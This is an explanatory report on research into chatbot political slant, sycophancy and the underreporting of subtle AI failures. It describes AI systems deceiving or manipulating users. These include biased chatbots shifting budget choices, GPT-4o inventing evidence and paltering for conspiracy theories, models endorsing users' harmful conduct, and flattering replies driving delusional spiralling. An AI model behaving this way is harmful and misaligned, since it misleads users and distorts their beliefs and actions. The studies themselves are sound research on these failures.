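Participants were more alert in an experiment where they talked to a chatbot. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) gave each of 299 Americans, half Republicans and half Democrats, a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5 without saying which.

In one task, participants divided a city's spare funds among four services, discussed the plan with the chatbot, and then revised it. The chatbot influenced people whose politics it opposed. Democrats with the conservative chatbot moved 5.7% of the money away from education on average and gave an extra 5.5% to services for veterans. Republicans with the liberal chatbot moved 6.6% away from public safety and gave an extra 5.0% to education.

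The three versions used similar persuasion techniques but framed the budget differently. The conservative version emphasized citizens' safety and veterans' sacrifices, while the liberal version emphasized education and a fairer society. None of these themes is false, and a real mayor might raise any of them.

When the researchers asked, 54% of the participants with a biased chatbot said that it was biased. Random guessing between yes and no would have been right about half the time, and the analysis did not count how often people with the neutral version wrongly called it biased. The 54% may therefore include many guesses, which makes it hard to compare with the much lower results for writing assistants.

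Participants who recognized the bias were swayed about as much as those who did not, though Fisher and colleagues warn that the sample may have been too small to reveal a difference. If the result holds, users can recognize a bias and still be influenced by it. People who said they knew more than most about AI seemed slightly less affected, but the evidence was weak and their knowledge was self-reported.

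### Arguments for conspiracy theories

Reasonable people disagree about budgets and standardized testing, but most conspiracy theories are false, which makes them a harder test of whether people can recognize one-sided persuasion.

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a language model then argued for or against it. The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o that lacked its usual safeguards and was allowed to invent evidence.

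| Average result in the first experiment | Model argued for the theory | Model argued against it |
|---|---|---|
| Change in belief (0–100 scale) | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| New information (1–10) | 6.15 | 5.14 |
| Strength of arguments (1–5) | 4.11 | 3.84 |
| Adversarial or collaborative (−2 to 2) | 0.83 | 0.41 |

People whom the model had argued into a theory rated it as more informative, and gained more trust in AI, than people whom it had argued out of one. An automated fact-check marked as false 26.5% of the claims in favour of the theories and 11.8% of the claims against them, yet the two groups rated the model as almost equally unbiased.

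A developer who relied on the ratings would have preferred the more misleading version. The ratings don't necessarily mean that participants prefer falsehoods, though. Participants had chosen theories they half believed, so a model that argued against the theory was also challenging their judgement.

In the third experiment, Costello and colleagues told an ordinary version of GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. The share of false claims in favour of the theories fell to 5.9%, so a fact-checker checking each claim would find little to correct. The rise in belief also fell, to 4.6 points, but this remaining rise is the best evidence here that accurate sentences can mislead. The researchers call this paltering, using true statements to create a false impression, and suggest that the model did it by emphasizing suggestive facts and leaving out context.

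Corrections worked much better than the warnings in the Cornell study. After the first experiment, a second chatbot rebutted the false claims that each participant had heard. Belief fell by 19.2 points and ended 5.8 points below where it had started. A warning that an assistant is biased leaves the user to work out what to disregard, whereas these corrections addressed particular claims. The comparison isn't exact, because the corrections were full conversations with a persuasive model. Ordinary users of a misleading chatbot also have nobody who knows what it told them and can correct it within minutes, as the researchers did.

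The results give other reasons for optimism. When the model argued against a theory, 16% of participants changed their minds by at least 40 points, compared with 7% when it argued in favour. In the fourth experiment, participants also drafted social media posts. Arguments against a theory greatly changed what they were willing to share, while arguments in favour had little effect, so people may be more careful in public than their private beliefs suggest. Of the four newer models in that experiment, GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories even when instructed to promote them, while Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 usually followed the instructions.

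All of these experiments show what a biased assistant can do, but not whether ordinary products are slanted, which an audit can determine.

### An audit of voting advice

In October 2025, eight days before a general election, the Dutch data protection authority warned voters not to ask chatbots which party to choose. It had compared four chatbots with Kieskompas and StemWijzer, two established websites that match voters' opinions to party positions. According to the news aggregator Particle News, the chatbots were ChatGPT, Gemini, Mistral and Grok, and the authority used simulated voters whose views matched those of particular parties.

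*AP warns* (2025), a press release from the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, reports that chatbots asked for voting advice recommended one of the same two parties first in more than 56% of cases. For one chatbot, the figure was over 80%. Dutch News' *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) puts the far-right PVV at 30% and GroenLinks-PvdA, an alliance of greens and social democrats, at 25%. The chatbots tended to send voters with right-wing views to the PVV and voters with left-wing views to GroenLinks-PvdA. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, reports that several other parties hardly ever appeared, even for voters whose positions matched theirs perfectly.

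A conservative voter who was matched with the PVV would have seen nothing odd, because the party is on the right. Voters who also used StemWijzer could often have noticed that the results differed, but a single mismatch would have looked like an isolated error. Only someone who entered many different sets of opinions could see that the chatbots matched most of them to the same two parties.

The audit also shows that finding a slant can depend on what researchers measure. The recommendations were split almost evenly between a party of the right and an alliance of the left, so a test that looked only for a left–right tilt might have found little wrong. The slant was against smaller parties and those between the two sides. The simulated voters agreed with one party more neatly than most people do, which may affect the exact percentages. But it also makes the missing parties harder to excuse,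 because voters who match a party perfectly should be the easiest to advise.

University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) reports a similar pattern in Denmark, where chatbots recommended the Red–Green Alliance, the Moderates and Liberal Alliance disproportionately often. Some models never put the Conservatives or Venstre first. Again, the tilt does not fit a left-right divide well, since the favoured parties come from the left, the centre and the right.

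Some bad voting advice is easy to recognize. A government answer published by the Dutch lower house (Tweede Kamer, 2026) refers to a news report about a voting aid that recommended parties not standing in the election. A voter who looked for such a party on the ballot paper would notice the error at once. According to the same answer, the output of AI voting aids often looks good at first sight without being accurate or neutral.

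### When people can compare answers

People perceive political slant when researchers give them answers to compare. Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall showed 10,007 Americans pairs of answers to questions on 30 political topics, drawn from 24 models whose names were hidden. According to their abstract, in Marginal Revolution's *New data on the political slant of AI models* (2025), respondents perceived nearly all the models as significantly left-leaning, and many Democrats agreed. The Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that respondents saw a left-leaning slant in nearly all models on 18 of the 30 questions.

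The agreement between the parties matters because, if only Republicans had seen a slant, they might have been reacting to any answer they disliked. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) adds that respondents saw Google's models as the most neutral and OpenAI's as the most slanted. A simple instruction to be neutral made the answers seem less slanted. The models date from early 2025 or before, so the rankings may no longer hold.

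These results are evidence that users can notice slant, but unlike ordinary users, the respondents saw a second answer to the same question, and the researchers had asked them to look for slant. Each respondent made about 18 assessments on average, too few to establish a 60/40 tilt on their own, while the researchers had 180,126 in total.

Developers also make such comparisons. In *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Anthropic describes sending its models pairs of requests from opposing political positions, such as requests for two essays on the same policy, and checking whether the models answer both equally willingly and thoroughly. It rated Claude Sonnet 4.5 as even-handed in 94% of pairs. Paired requests are a good way to find a tilt that neither answer would reveal alone, but Anthropic was testing its own product and used a Claude model to do the grading.

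In *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), OpenAI scored answers for faults such as covering only one side or presenting a political opinion as the model's own. It estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT answers showed signs of political bias. Most ChatGPT conversations are not about politics, so the share among political answers must be higher. Scoring answers individually will also miss a slant that shows only across many answers, each acceptable on its own.

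### What counts as neutral

OpenAI's low figure and the survey's finding that its models seemed the most slanted could both be right, because they concern different models and use different standards of neutrality.

One standard is equal treatment, which Anthropic's pairs measure. It suits questions about values, such as whether drivers or residents should have priority in a city centre, but it works badly when the evidence strongly favours one side. Giving equal space to both sides on whether smoking causes cancer, for example, would mislead the user.

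Following the evidence solves that problem for facts, but evidence cannot establish how much a minute of a driver's time is worth compared with cleaner air. People also disagree about which questions the evidence has settled, so a chatbot that follows it will still look slanted to some of them.

Another possibility is to match public opinion. Researchers at Stanford built OpinionQA, a test that compares models' answers to survey questions with the public's. Stanford HAI's *Assessing Political Bias in Language Models* reports that models refined with human feedback tended towards the views of more liberal, better-educated and richer people. The researchers warned against treating a perfect match as the goal. A majority can be wrong, and a model that matched American opinion would be slanted by the standards of most other countries.

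Westwood, Grimmer and Hall let users judge slant rather than judging it themselves, and count an answer as neutral if people from both parties see it that way. But an accurate answer can seem biased to people who hold a false belief, and a vague answer can satisfy everyone without telling them anything. When the researchers prompted models to be neutral, the answers did become more ambivalent.

The Trump administration wants AI to be "free from ideological bias", but Hall points out in Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture* that the government has not yet explained how to define or measure such bias. He argues that until better tools exist, technology executives in effect decide which way their models lean.

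Even a chatbot that declines to take sides can shift people's opinions. The neutral chatbot in the experiment by Fisher and colleagues refused to take a position on 76% of the statements in a political questionnaire. Yet after using it to learn about little-known policies that liberals tend to support, both Republicans and Democrats moved towards the liberal position. The information may have been subtly slanted, or the policies may appeal to people who hear about them for the first time.

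The Dutch audit avoids much of this dispute because it used the voter's own opinions as the reference point. The two websites still had to choose which issues to ask about and how to weight them, and different choices could have changed some matches. But few voters of any party would accept a recommendation that ignored the opinions they had just given.

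## Agreement that feels like good advice

Sycophancy is a slant towards whoever is asking, and users are unlikely to notice it because it matches what they already think.

Suppose a woman owns a bakery with a friend and wants to leave and open her own. She mistakenly tells a chatbot that their partnership agreement lets her leave without notice. She pastes in a plan for the new shop that leaves out the rent, and mentions that she copied the customer list without telling her friend. The chatbot agrees that she is free to go, calls the plan impressive, and describes copying the list as an understandable way to protect her livelihood.

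### Claims, work and conduct

When the chatbot tells her she is free to go, it agrees with a false claim. The partnership agreement would expose the error, but she thinks she knows what it says, and the reply gives her no reason to reread it. Language models often agree with false claims. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) cites a test of seven model families in which a statement such as "I believe the answer is X" led models to agree with incorrect beliefs 63.7% of the time on average.

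Praise for weak work is harder to recognize as undeserved, because the faults that remain in a person's best effort are mostly ones the person can't see. If the woman had known that her plan needed a line for rent, she would have included one. Batista and Griffiths open their paper with an exchange in which a user proposes a paper about sycophantic AI and belief, and Gemini 3 Pro calls it a "strong, timely, and high-impact research topic". The idea may well have been good, but the user could not know how much the praise meant without seeing how the model responds to bad ideas.

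The reply about the customer list endorses her conduct, and no one can check against a document whether it should have. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) call this social sycophancy, meaning that the model affirms the user's actions, perspectives or self-image. It can do so even while contradicting what the user wrote, as when someone writes "I think I did something wrong" and the chatbot replies "You did what's right for you".

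The chatbot has heard only the user's side of the bakery dispute, and she chose what to include. If she doubts its answer about notice, she can read the agreement, but the person best placed to correct her about the list is the friend she has not told.

### How often models side with the user

Cheng and colleagues, mostly at Stanford University, measured how often 11 models endorsed what users had done or planned to do. The models included GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and open models such as Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek. The researchers tested them on 3,027 general requests for advice, 6,560 statements describing harmful actions such as forging a signature, and 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole. On this Reddit forum, people describe a conflict and other members vote on whether the writer was in the wrong. The researchers chose only posts where the vote had gone against the writer.

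On average, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The article does not make clear whether this is a relative increase or a difference in percentage points. On general requests for advice, the gap was 48% and humans affirmed the user in 39% of cases, so the models' rate would be about 58% if the increase is relative and 87% if it is in percentage points. The article's charts label each model with its difference from the human rate, which suggests percentage points.

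On the Reddit posts, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases. The human rate was zero because the researchers had selected only posts where the vote went against the writer, so a model that picked sides at random would also have looked sycophantic. The researchers would also need the models' verdicts on posts where the vote favoured the writer to show that the models were biased towards writers on this forum. The general requests for advice don't have this problem.

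The models endorsed the harmful actions in 47% of the replies that either clearly endorsed the action or clearly declined to. A typical model took a clear position in only 1,432 of its 6,560 replies, so its endorsements came to roughly a tenth of all replies. Cheng and colleagues consider it cautious to exclude the other replies, because a reply that takes no position can still encourage the user. An earlier version by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) gives the example of a user who writes "I think X. What should I do?" and receives suggestions that take X for granted.

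Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University objected in a letter to *Science* that people also flatter one another, so comments from strangers may be too strict a baseline. In their reply, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Cheng and colleagues concede that any single human baseline is imperfect because people use chatbots in several roles, including adviser, editor and assistant (letter and reply both quoted in Simanaitis, 2026, *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*). They chose judges with no stake in the conflict because users often see a chatbot as a neutral outsider. That choice seems fair for someone who asks "Was I wrong?", but less so for someone who has had a bad day and wants company.

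### Three experiments on quarrels

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma from Reddit, where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and read a single reply. In the other, participants messaged a chatbot for eight rounds about a real quarrel from their past. The responses either endorsed what the participant had done or disapproved of it.

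The table shows how participants who received endorsement differed from those who received disapproval, on scales from 1 to 7.

| What the experiment varied besides endorsement | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm or machine-like wording | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Whether the reply supposedly came from a person or an AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
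| Nothing else (live chat about a real quarrel) | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Repair meant apologizing, taking steps to improve the situation or changing one's own behaviour. In letters that participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had received disapproval apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsement. This may be partly because the endorsing replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view.

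Participants rated the endorsing replies 9–15% higher in quality, reported 6–9% more trust in the AI and were 13% more likely to say they would return to it with similar questions. They trusted a reply less when they believed an AI had written it than when they believed a person had, but it influenced them just as much. A warm tone did not measurably change their judgement of the quarrel.

The experiments had no neutral condition, so the differences in the table could come from endorsement making people more stubborn, disapproval making them more contrite, or both. Cheng and colleagues explain that participants often took "neutral" replies as implicit approval. A group that received no advice at all would have avoided this problem.

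The live chat is the most realistic of the experiments, but it is also the one where bad advice is hardest to identify, because nobody had established who was at fault in the participants' own quarrels. Some participants had presumably behaved well, and talking them into apologizing would have been bad advice.

### Why the flattering model seemed objective

Participants were equally likely to rate an AI as objective whether it always took the user's side or told them they were wrong, according to Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice*. In written comments, participants often called the flattering models "objective", "fair" or "honest".

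Wording may be one reason, since the models seldom told users outright that they were right and tended to use neutral, academic-sounding language. One user asked whether they were wrong for pretending to their girlfriend for two years that they were unemployed. The model replied, "Your actions, while unconventional, seem to stem from a genuine desire" to understand the relationship. Most people would recognize the gushing praise that made an update to GPT-4o notorious in April 2025, but this reply sounds more like tactful advice.

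Dan Jurafsky, the study's senior author, told Stanford that users "are aware that models behave in sycophantic and flattering ways" but don't realize that this is making them "more self-centered, more morally dogmatic". The second claim goes further than the experiments, which measured people's views of one quarrel, not lasting changes in character. But his contrast is consistent with the ratings of objectivity. People can know that chatbots flatter and still not recognize flattery in a particular reply, much as they can know that chatbots invent citations and still believe an invented one.

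Participants who saw the adviser as more objective were more strongly affected by its endorsement. Apparent objectivity may make flattery more persuasive, or people who already accept a verdict may be inclined to call its source objective.

### What an agreement is worth

An adviser's agreement is evidence only to the extent that the adviser would have disagreed if you had been wrong. Imagine an adviser who agrees with you 90% of the time when you are right and 80% of the time when you are wrong. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives

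odds of being right after *n* agreements = odds before × (0.9 ÷ 0.8)ⁿ

This assumes that the agreements are independent of one another, given whether you are right. A user who overestimates the adviser's frankness and thinks it agrees only 10% of the time when they are wrong will multiply the odds by nine for each agreement instead of by 1.125.

| Agreements in a row | Confidence they justify | Confidence of the user who overestimates the adviser |
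|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 53% | 90% |
| 2 | 56% | 98.8% |
| 3 | 59% | 99.9% |

The user's only mistake is in estimating how often the adviser agrees with people who are wrong. The user's arithmetic is correct, and the adviser may not have lied. The user would need 25 agreements in a row to justify even 95% confidence.

A disagreement from the same adviser is much more informative. It happens 10% of the time when you are right and 20% when you are wrong, so it should lower your confidence from 50% to 33%. Someone with a flattering adviser should therefore pay most attention to its rare objections.

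Users could in principle detect the flattery by counting how often the adviser agrees with them. Someone who is right half the time and believes the adviser is frank should expect agreement on 50% of questions, but would get it on 85%. The gap is much smaller for people who think highly of their own judgement. A user who is right 90% of the time should expect agreement on 82% of questions and would get it on 89%. A user who believes they are right 90% of the time, but is actually right only half the time, would also expect 82% and would get 85%, so they would have no reason to suspect flattery.

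As with slant, repeated answers in one conversation are not independent. If the bakery owner asks three times whether she was justified in copying the list, three agreements may give her little more evidence than one.

### Examples that fit the guess

A chatbot can also mislead by choosing evidence that fits what the user already believes. Batista and Griffiths tested this with a version of a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason. They showed 557 people the numbers 2-4-6 and asked them to guess the rule behind the sequence. In each of three rounds, participants stated a guess and rated their confidence in it. Between rounds, a chatbot running GPT-5.1 showed them another sequence that followed the rule.

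The rule was that all three numbers are even. Many people guess something narrower, such as "each number goes up by two". If the chatbot responds with 8-10-12, the example is genuine, but it fits both the guess and the real rule, so it doesn't show which is right. A sequence such as 2-8-14 would show that the guess is too narrow.

| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence (0–100 scale) |
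|---|---|---|
| At random from sequences of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| As GPT-5.1 did without instructions on choosing them | 5.9% | +5.4 |

Participants with ordinary GPT-5.1 did about as badly as those whose chatbot was instructed to confirm their guesses, and they also became more confident. In a fifth group, whose chatbot was instructed to praise participants and make them feel intelligent, 11.8% found the rule. The choice of examples therefore seems to have done more harm than the compliments did.

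Batista and Griffiths also model mathematically what happens when a chatbot draws its examples from the user's current guess instead of from the world, and the user treats them as independent evidence. Averaged over many users, each example leaves the probability of every possible guess unchanged, so the group gets no closer to the truth. But each user, even one without vanity or wishful thinking, sees one confirming example after another and becomes surer of the guess they started with.

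The fivefold gap between the random sequences and ordinary GPT-5.1 comes from an exploratory comparison that the researchers had not registered in advance. Their planned comparison between confirming and contradicting sequences showed a statistically significant difference in confidence, but not in how many people found the rule. The task took about five minutes, and participants had little at stake. It is also debatable whether GPT-5.1 was being sycophantic. A model that is given 2-4-6 and offers 8-10-12 may only be continuing the most obvious pattern, although this misleads the participant in the same way.

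### How small agreements build up

In a long conversation, each question can build on the chatbot's previous agreement. The bakery owner might begin by saying that her friend has been distant. If the chatbot agrees that this is worrying, she may ask whether the friend is hiding something, and then whether she should move money out of the shared account before it is too late. Each step goes only a little further than the last, but she would probably have noticed a problem if the chatbot had proposed emptying the account in its first reply.

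*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) presents a formal model of this process. A simulated user who follows Bayes' rule perfectly starts undecided on a yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe, and talks with a chatbot for 100 rounds, each with four steps.

1. The user voices one of the two opinions. The more confident she is in an opinion, the more likely she is to voice it.
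2. The chatbot looks at two facts. Each has a 3 in 5 chance of pointing towards the truth and a 2 in 5 chance of pointing away from it.
3. The chatbot reports one fact. An impartial reply reports either of them at random. A sycophantic reply reports whatever best supports the opinion that the user has just voiced, and invents it if necessary.
4. The user revises her belief on the assumption that the chatbot is impartial.

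Chandra and colleagues counted how often users became at least 99% confident in the false answer. Each report shifts the odds by a factor of 1.5 toward one answer or the other, so a user reaches that level after hearing 12 more reports for the false answer than for the true one. With an impartial chatbot, the chance of this is below 1%. With a chatbot that always flattered, it happened in half of the simulations, because the user became convinced of whichever opinion she voiced first. Even when only a tenth of the replies were sycophantic, the rate was significantly higher than with the impartial chatbot.

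Preventing the chatbot from inventing facts helped but did not solve the problem. A true fact chosen at random would support a false opinion 40% of the time, but a chatbot with two true facts to choose from can find at least one that supports it 64% of the time. The user then hears only true facts, but more of them support the false opinion than oppose it.

The researchers also simulated users who knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic and tried to work out how sycophantic it was. Far fewer of these users were badly misled, and those who were had mostly used chatbots that flattered moderately. When at least 60% of the replies were sycophantic, users began to detect the flattery and discount the replies. When the chatbot used only true facts, its bias was harder to detect, and it misled these users more often than a chatbot that made things up.

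The remaining risk to the wary users was small in absolute terms. Because they allowed correctly for the whole range of chatbots they might be facing, Bayes' rule limits the share who can be 99% sure and wrong to about 1%, averaged over all levels of sycophancy. Chandra and colleagues answer that even a very slight increase in risk is dangerous in a product with so many users.

The simulated user also gets information only from the chatbot. A real person who wonders about vaccines has a doctor, relatives and the news, any of which can interrupt the process. The model shows that careful reasoning is not enough protection for someone who relies on one flattering source. It does not estimate how many people are in that position.

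Allan Brooks is one of the people whose experience prompted the model. In 2025, during long conversations with a chatbot, he came to believe that he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery. Chandra and colleagues report that, according to the transcripts, Brooks eventually suspected the chatbot of sycophancy but continued to spiral. He could not tell from this suspicion whether the mathematics was right, because a sycophantic chatbot would also praise a real discovery. To find out, he needed a test from outside the conversation, such as a mathematician's opinion.

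### A million and a half conversations

Brooks's case is extreme. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 to find out how common milder versions are. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude, so this is a company's study of its own product.

The researchers consider a person disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Transcripts rarely show any of this directly, so the researchers measured disempowerment potential, which is whether a conversation was of a kind that could lead to disempowerment. A smaller model first screened out conversations with negligible relevance, such as purely technical ones, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest. The rates below are the ones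 Anthropic published with the study.

| Potential for | Example | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | Claude confirms a user's suspicion that colleagues are spying on them | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Distorted value judgements | Claude declares a user's partner "toxic" and says what the user should value | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Distorted actions | Claude writes a message to a relative, and the user sends it unchanged | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

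These rates measure the potential for harm, not actual harm. If a user with vague symptoms diagnosed themselves with a rare disease and Claude confirmed it without caveats, the conversation counted as severe. Some users who diagnose themselves are right, and that reply would not have harmed them. The ratings are also approximate. Sharma and colleagues report that more than 95% of them were within one level of a human's rating, but this is a lenient test because there were only four levels (none, mild, moderate and severe).

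Most conversations raised no concern. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, the highest rate of any topic, compared with below 1% for software development. When beliefs were at risk, the usual cause was sycophantic validation, and outright invention was rare. The beliefs were most often about what somebody else was thinking or feeling, which neither Claude nor the user could look up.

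In most of the transcripts that put users' beliefs at risk, the potential for distortion grew as the conversation went on. Typically, users asked for confirmation, received it, and added to the belief. In conversations about values and actions, the potential for distortion was mostly stable, with users returning for one verdict or script after another. Users seldom pushed back, and most were looking for the answers they got. Anthropic concludes that reducing sycophancy is necessary but not sufficient.

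### Ratings before and after acting

Sharma and colleagues examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential received a larger share of thumbs up than average. This was true for beliefs, value judgements and actions.

Ratings were below average when a user showed signs of having actually adopted a value judgement or taken an action that was not their own. In the main sample, for example, some users sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, then came back to write "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition". These users recognized the failure on their own after seeing the consequences. However, the low ratings are partly a product of the method, because the researchers used expressions of regret as one of the signs to identify such cases.

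By contrast, users who appeared to have adopted a false belief, and in some cases acted on it by ending a relationship or confronting someone, still rated their conversations more favourably than average. A person who regrets a message has seen how the other person reacted to it, but someone who now believes that their colleagues are plotting against them may take a cold reaction as further proof.

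Signs of an adopted false belief appeared in about 1 in 2,100 conversations in the main sample, and signs of a regretted or uncharacteristic action in about 1 in 5,600. The true rates are probably higher, because users who regret a message have no particular reason to return and tell Claude. The users who gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down may not be typical, since people tend to rate conversations they found very good or very bad.

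### When agreement is what the user needs

Agreement is often correct, and support can help even when it doesn't resolve anything. Someone who blames herself for a partner's violence needs to hear that it was not her fault, and a chatbot that looked for the partner's side of the story would fail her. Yet her reluctance to apologize would score badly on Cheng and colleagues' measure of willingness to repair a relationship. In the letter that Simanaitis quotes, Meng warns that making chatbots less sycophantic could also make them seem less empathetic and less pleasant to use.

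A chatbot can be kind, however, without endorsing what the user did. In the experiment that varied the wording of the replies, a warm reply that disapproved of the participant's conduct moved their judgement about as much as a cold, disapproving one. A chatbot could tell the bakery owner that leaving a business with a friend is painful, and also that her friend would want to know about the list. She might like that reply less than an endorsement, since participants gave disapproving replies lower ratings.

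Chandra and colleagues cite several studies in which people who noticed a chatbot's flattery became more skeptical. One compared the chatbot to a "yes man" whom nobody takes seriously. Others in the same studies noticed the flattery and welcomed it. One described it as "manipulating you, just not in a bad way". Whether the flattery is a failure for these users depends on whether they would still welcome it if they knew how it was affecting their decisions.

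How long the effects last is much less certain. Cheng and colleagues questioned participants straight after a single reply or conversation, and Sharma and colleagues could not follow users from one conversation to the next. The effects may fade once a friend or sibling gives a different opinion, or they may accumulate, since people said they were more likely to go back to the chatbot that had agreed with them. The bakery owner will probably learn eventually what her friend thinks about the customer list, but not how her friend would have reacted if she had owned up on the first day.

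## Why strange and offensive failures become public and quiet ones do not

Suppose the bakery owner comes to think the chatbot gave her bad advice about the customer list. Outsiders will learn of it only if she shows someone the conversation, which would also reveal that she copied the list. A user who receives an absurd recipe has no such reason to keep quiet.

### From a failure to the public record

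A failure normally becomes public only if someone recognizes it, records it and posts it, and other people then spread or report it. The chance of all this is the product of the chances at each step, so one unlikely step is enough to keep most failures private.

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar funnel for public databases of AI incidents. The harm has to be detectable, somebody has to attribute it to an AI system, a record has to survive and reach a person who reports it, and a database has to pick up the report. The paper argues that biases at these stages "compound multiplicatively" but does not estimate the chance of passing each stage.

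An example with invented figures shows how large the effect can be. Suppose chatbots produce a million failures, 10,000 of them outlandish and 990,000 quiet. In the table, recording and posting are a single step.

| Invented figures | Outlandish | Quiet |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 10,000 | 990,000 |
| Chance that the user recognizes the failure | 0.9 | 0.05 |
| Chance that the user then records and posts it | 0.01 | 0.001 |
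| Chance that others spread or report it | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| Expected number that become public | 4.5 | 0.25 |

Quiet failures outnumber outlandish ones 99 to 1, but the public hears of about 18 outlandish failures for every quiet one. In nearly four out of five such batches of a million, no quiet failure would become public.

An outlandish failure is 1,800 times as likely to become public as a quiet one. Users are 18 times as likely to recognize it and, once they do, 10 times as likely to post about it, and the post is 10 times as likely to spread. Better recognition alone would therefore not make the public record accurate. If users recognized quiet failures as often as outlandish ones, about 4.5 of each would become public, even though quiet failures are 99 times as common.

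Other invented figures would give a different ratio. If outlandish failures were only three times as likely as quiet ones to pass each step, they would be 27 times as likely to become public, and the public would hear of nearly four quiet failures for every outlandish one. The public record would still badly understate the share of quiet failures, but it would not make them look rarer than outlandish ones.

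The calculation also treats every failure as a separate event, but a search engine may show the same wrong summary to many people, and a single post can expose it. At the rates in the table, an outlandish answer would have to reach about 1,500 users to have an even chance of becoming public, and a quiet one about 2.8 million. A quiet error in the answer to a very common question may therefore become public eventually, but one in an answer about a single user's family quarrel almost certainly won't.

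### What makes a failure legible

A failure that is easy to recognize fits in one screenshot, and a stranger can judge it without expertise. Posting it reveals nothing embarrassing about the user, and it is obvious who is to blame for the failure.

Many of the failures in earlier sections lack at least one of these features. A conversation that drifts over hundreds of messages does not fit in one image. An inaccurate description of a court ruling looks correct to anyone who has not read the ruling. Someone who posts a bad answer about their symptoms also makes those symptoms public. Readers of the Mount Shasta story could blame either Gemini or the hikers.

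There is little direct evidence about which chatbot answers people share. *Is AI mingling or bullying me?* (2025) analysed over 3,900 screenshots of replies from Robert, a chatbot that replies to randomly chosen posts on the Chinese social network Weibo. The screenshots were shared in the "Robert Victims Alliance", which more than 390,000 people have joined because Robert's replies are so unpredictable. A baffling reply is easy to recognize, and the person who posts it can present themselves as the victim. But the collection contains only replies that users chose to submit, so it cannot show how much more often people share strange replies than ordinary ones. Many members probably post for fun rather than to report a fault.

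Users also need a record to share. *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compares chatbots with older sources of medical guidance. A clinician's advice leaves an entry in the patient's chart, and a harmful drug leads to an adverse-event report, but only the user and the company can see what a chatbot said.

A case report describes a 60-year-old man who wanted to cut chloride out of his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced table salt with sodium bromide, and he ended up in hospital with paranoia and hallucinations. His doctors learned about ChatGPT only after days of treatment, when he was lucid enough to explain the substitution. They could not retrieve the conversation, so they never established what ChatGPT had told him.

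The case became public because the consequences were severe and strange enough for doctors to investigate and write up. DeVerna and colleagues contrast it with one in which a chatbot wrongly reassures a user about a symptom. That failure could be more harmful, but if a doctor diagnoses the illness months later, the patient may never connect the delay with the chatbot.

### How far incident databases depend on the news

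Researchers who want more than anecdotes often turn to incident databases. Volunteers submit reports to the AI Incident Database, and human editors review them. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which uses language models to sort clusters of news articles. According to Mengesha and colleagues, in 2026 the database held 1,460 incidents, while the monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards (events that could plausibly lead to an incident).

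Both databases depend heavily on what editors choose to publish. Most contributors to the AI Incident Database submit articles they happen to read, although some search actively. 123 named people supplied 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, point out that incidents in the media are likely to be surprising or controversial. Only a very small fraction of those reach the database, almost all through reports in English. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which studied 1,901 incidents, adds that such databases overrepresent large, English-speaking AI companies.

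The same bias affects research on children. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examined 1,331 incidents involving children and acknowledges that its method favours "acute, legally visible, and socially alarming events". Growing dependence on a chatbot, or subtle persuasion, rarely produces a single event that anyone could report. Journalists, litigants, regulators or platforms reported all of the incidents, and none includes a child's own account.

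News coverage can also distort trends. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) notes that greater public interest in AI leads to more reports, while individual incidents may attract less coverage as AI becomes routine. An absurd answer that made headlines in 2024 might not be reported now, even if chatbots gave it just as often.

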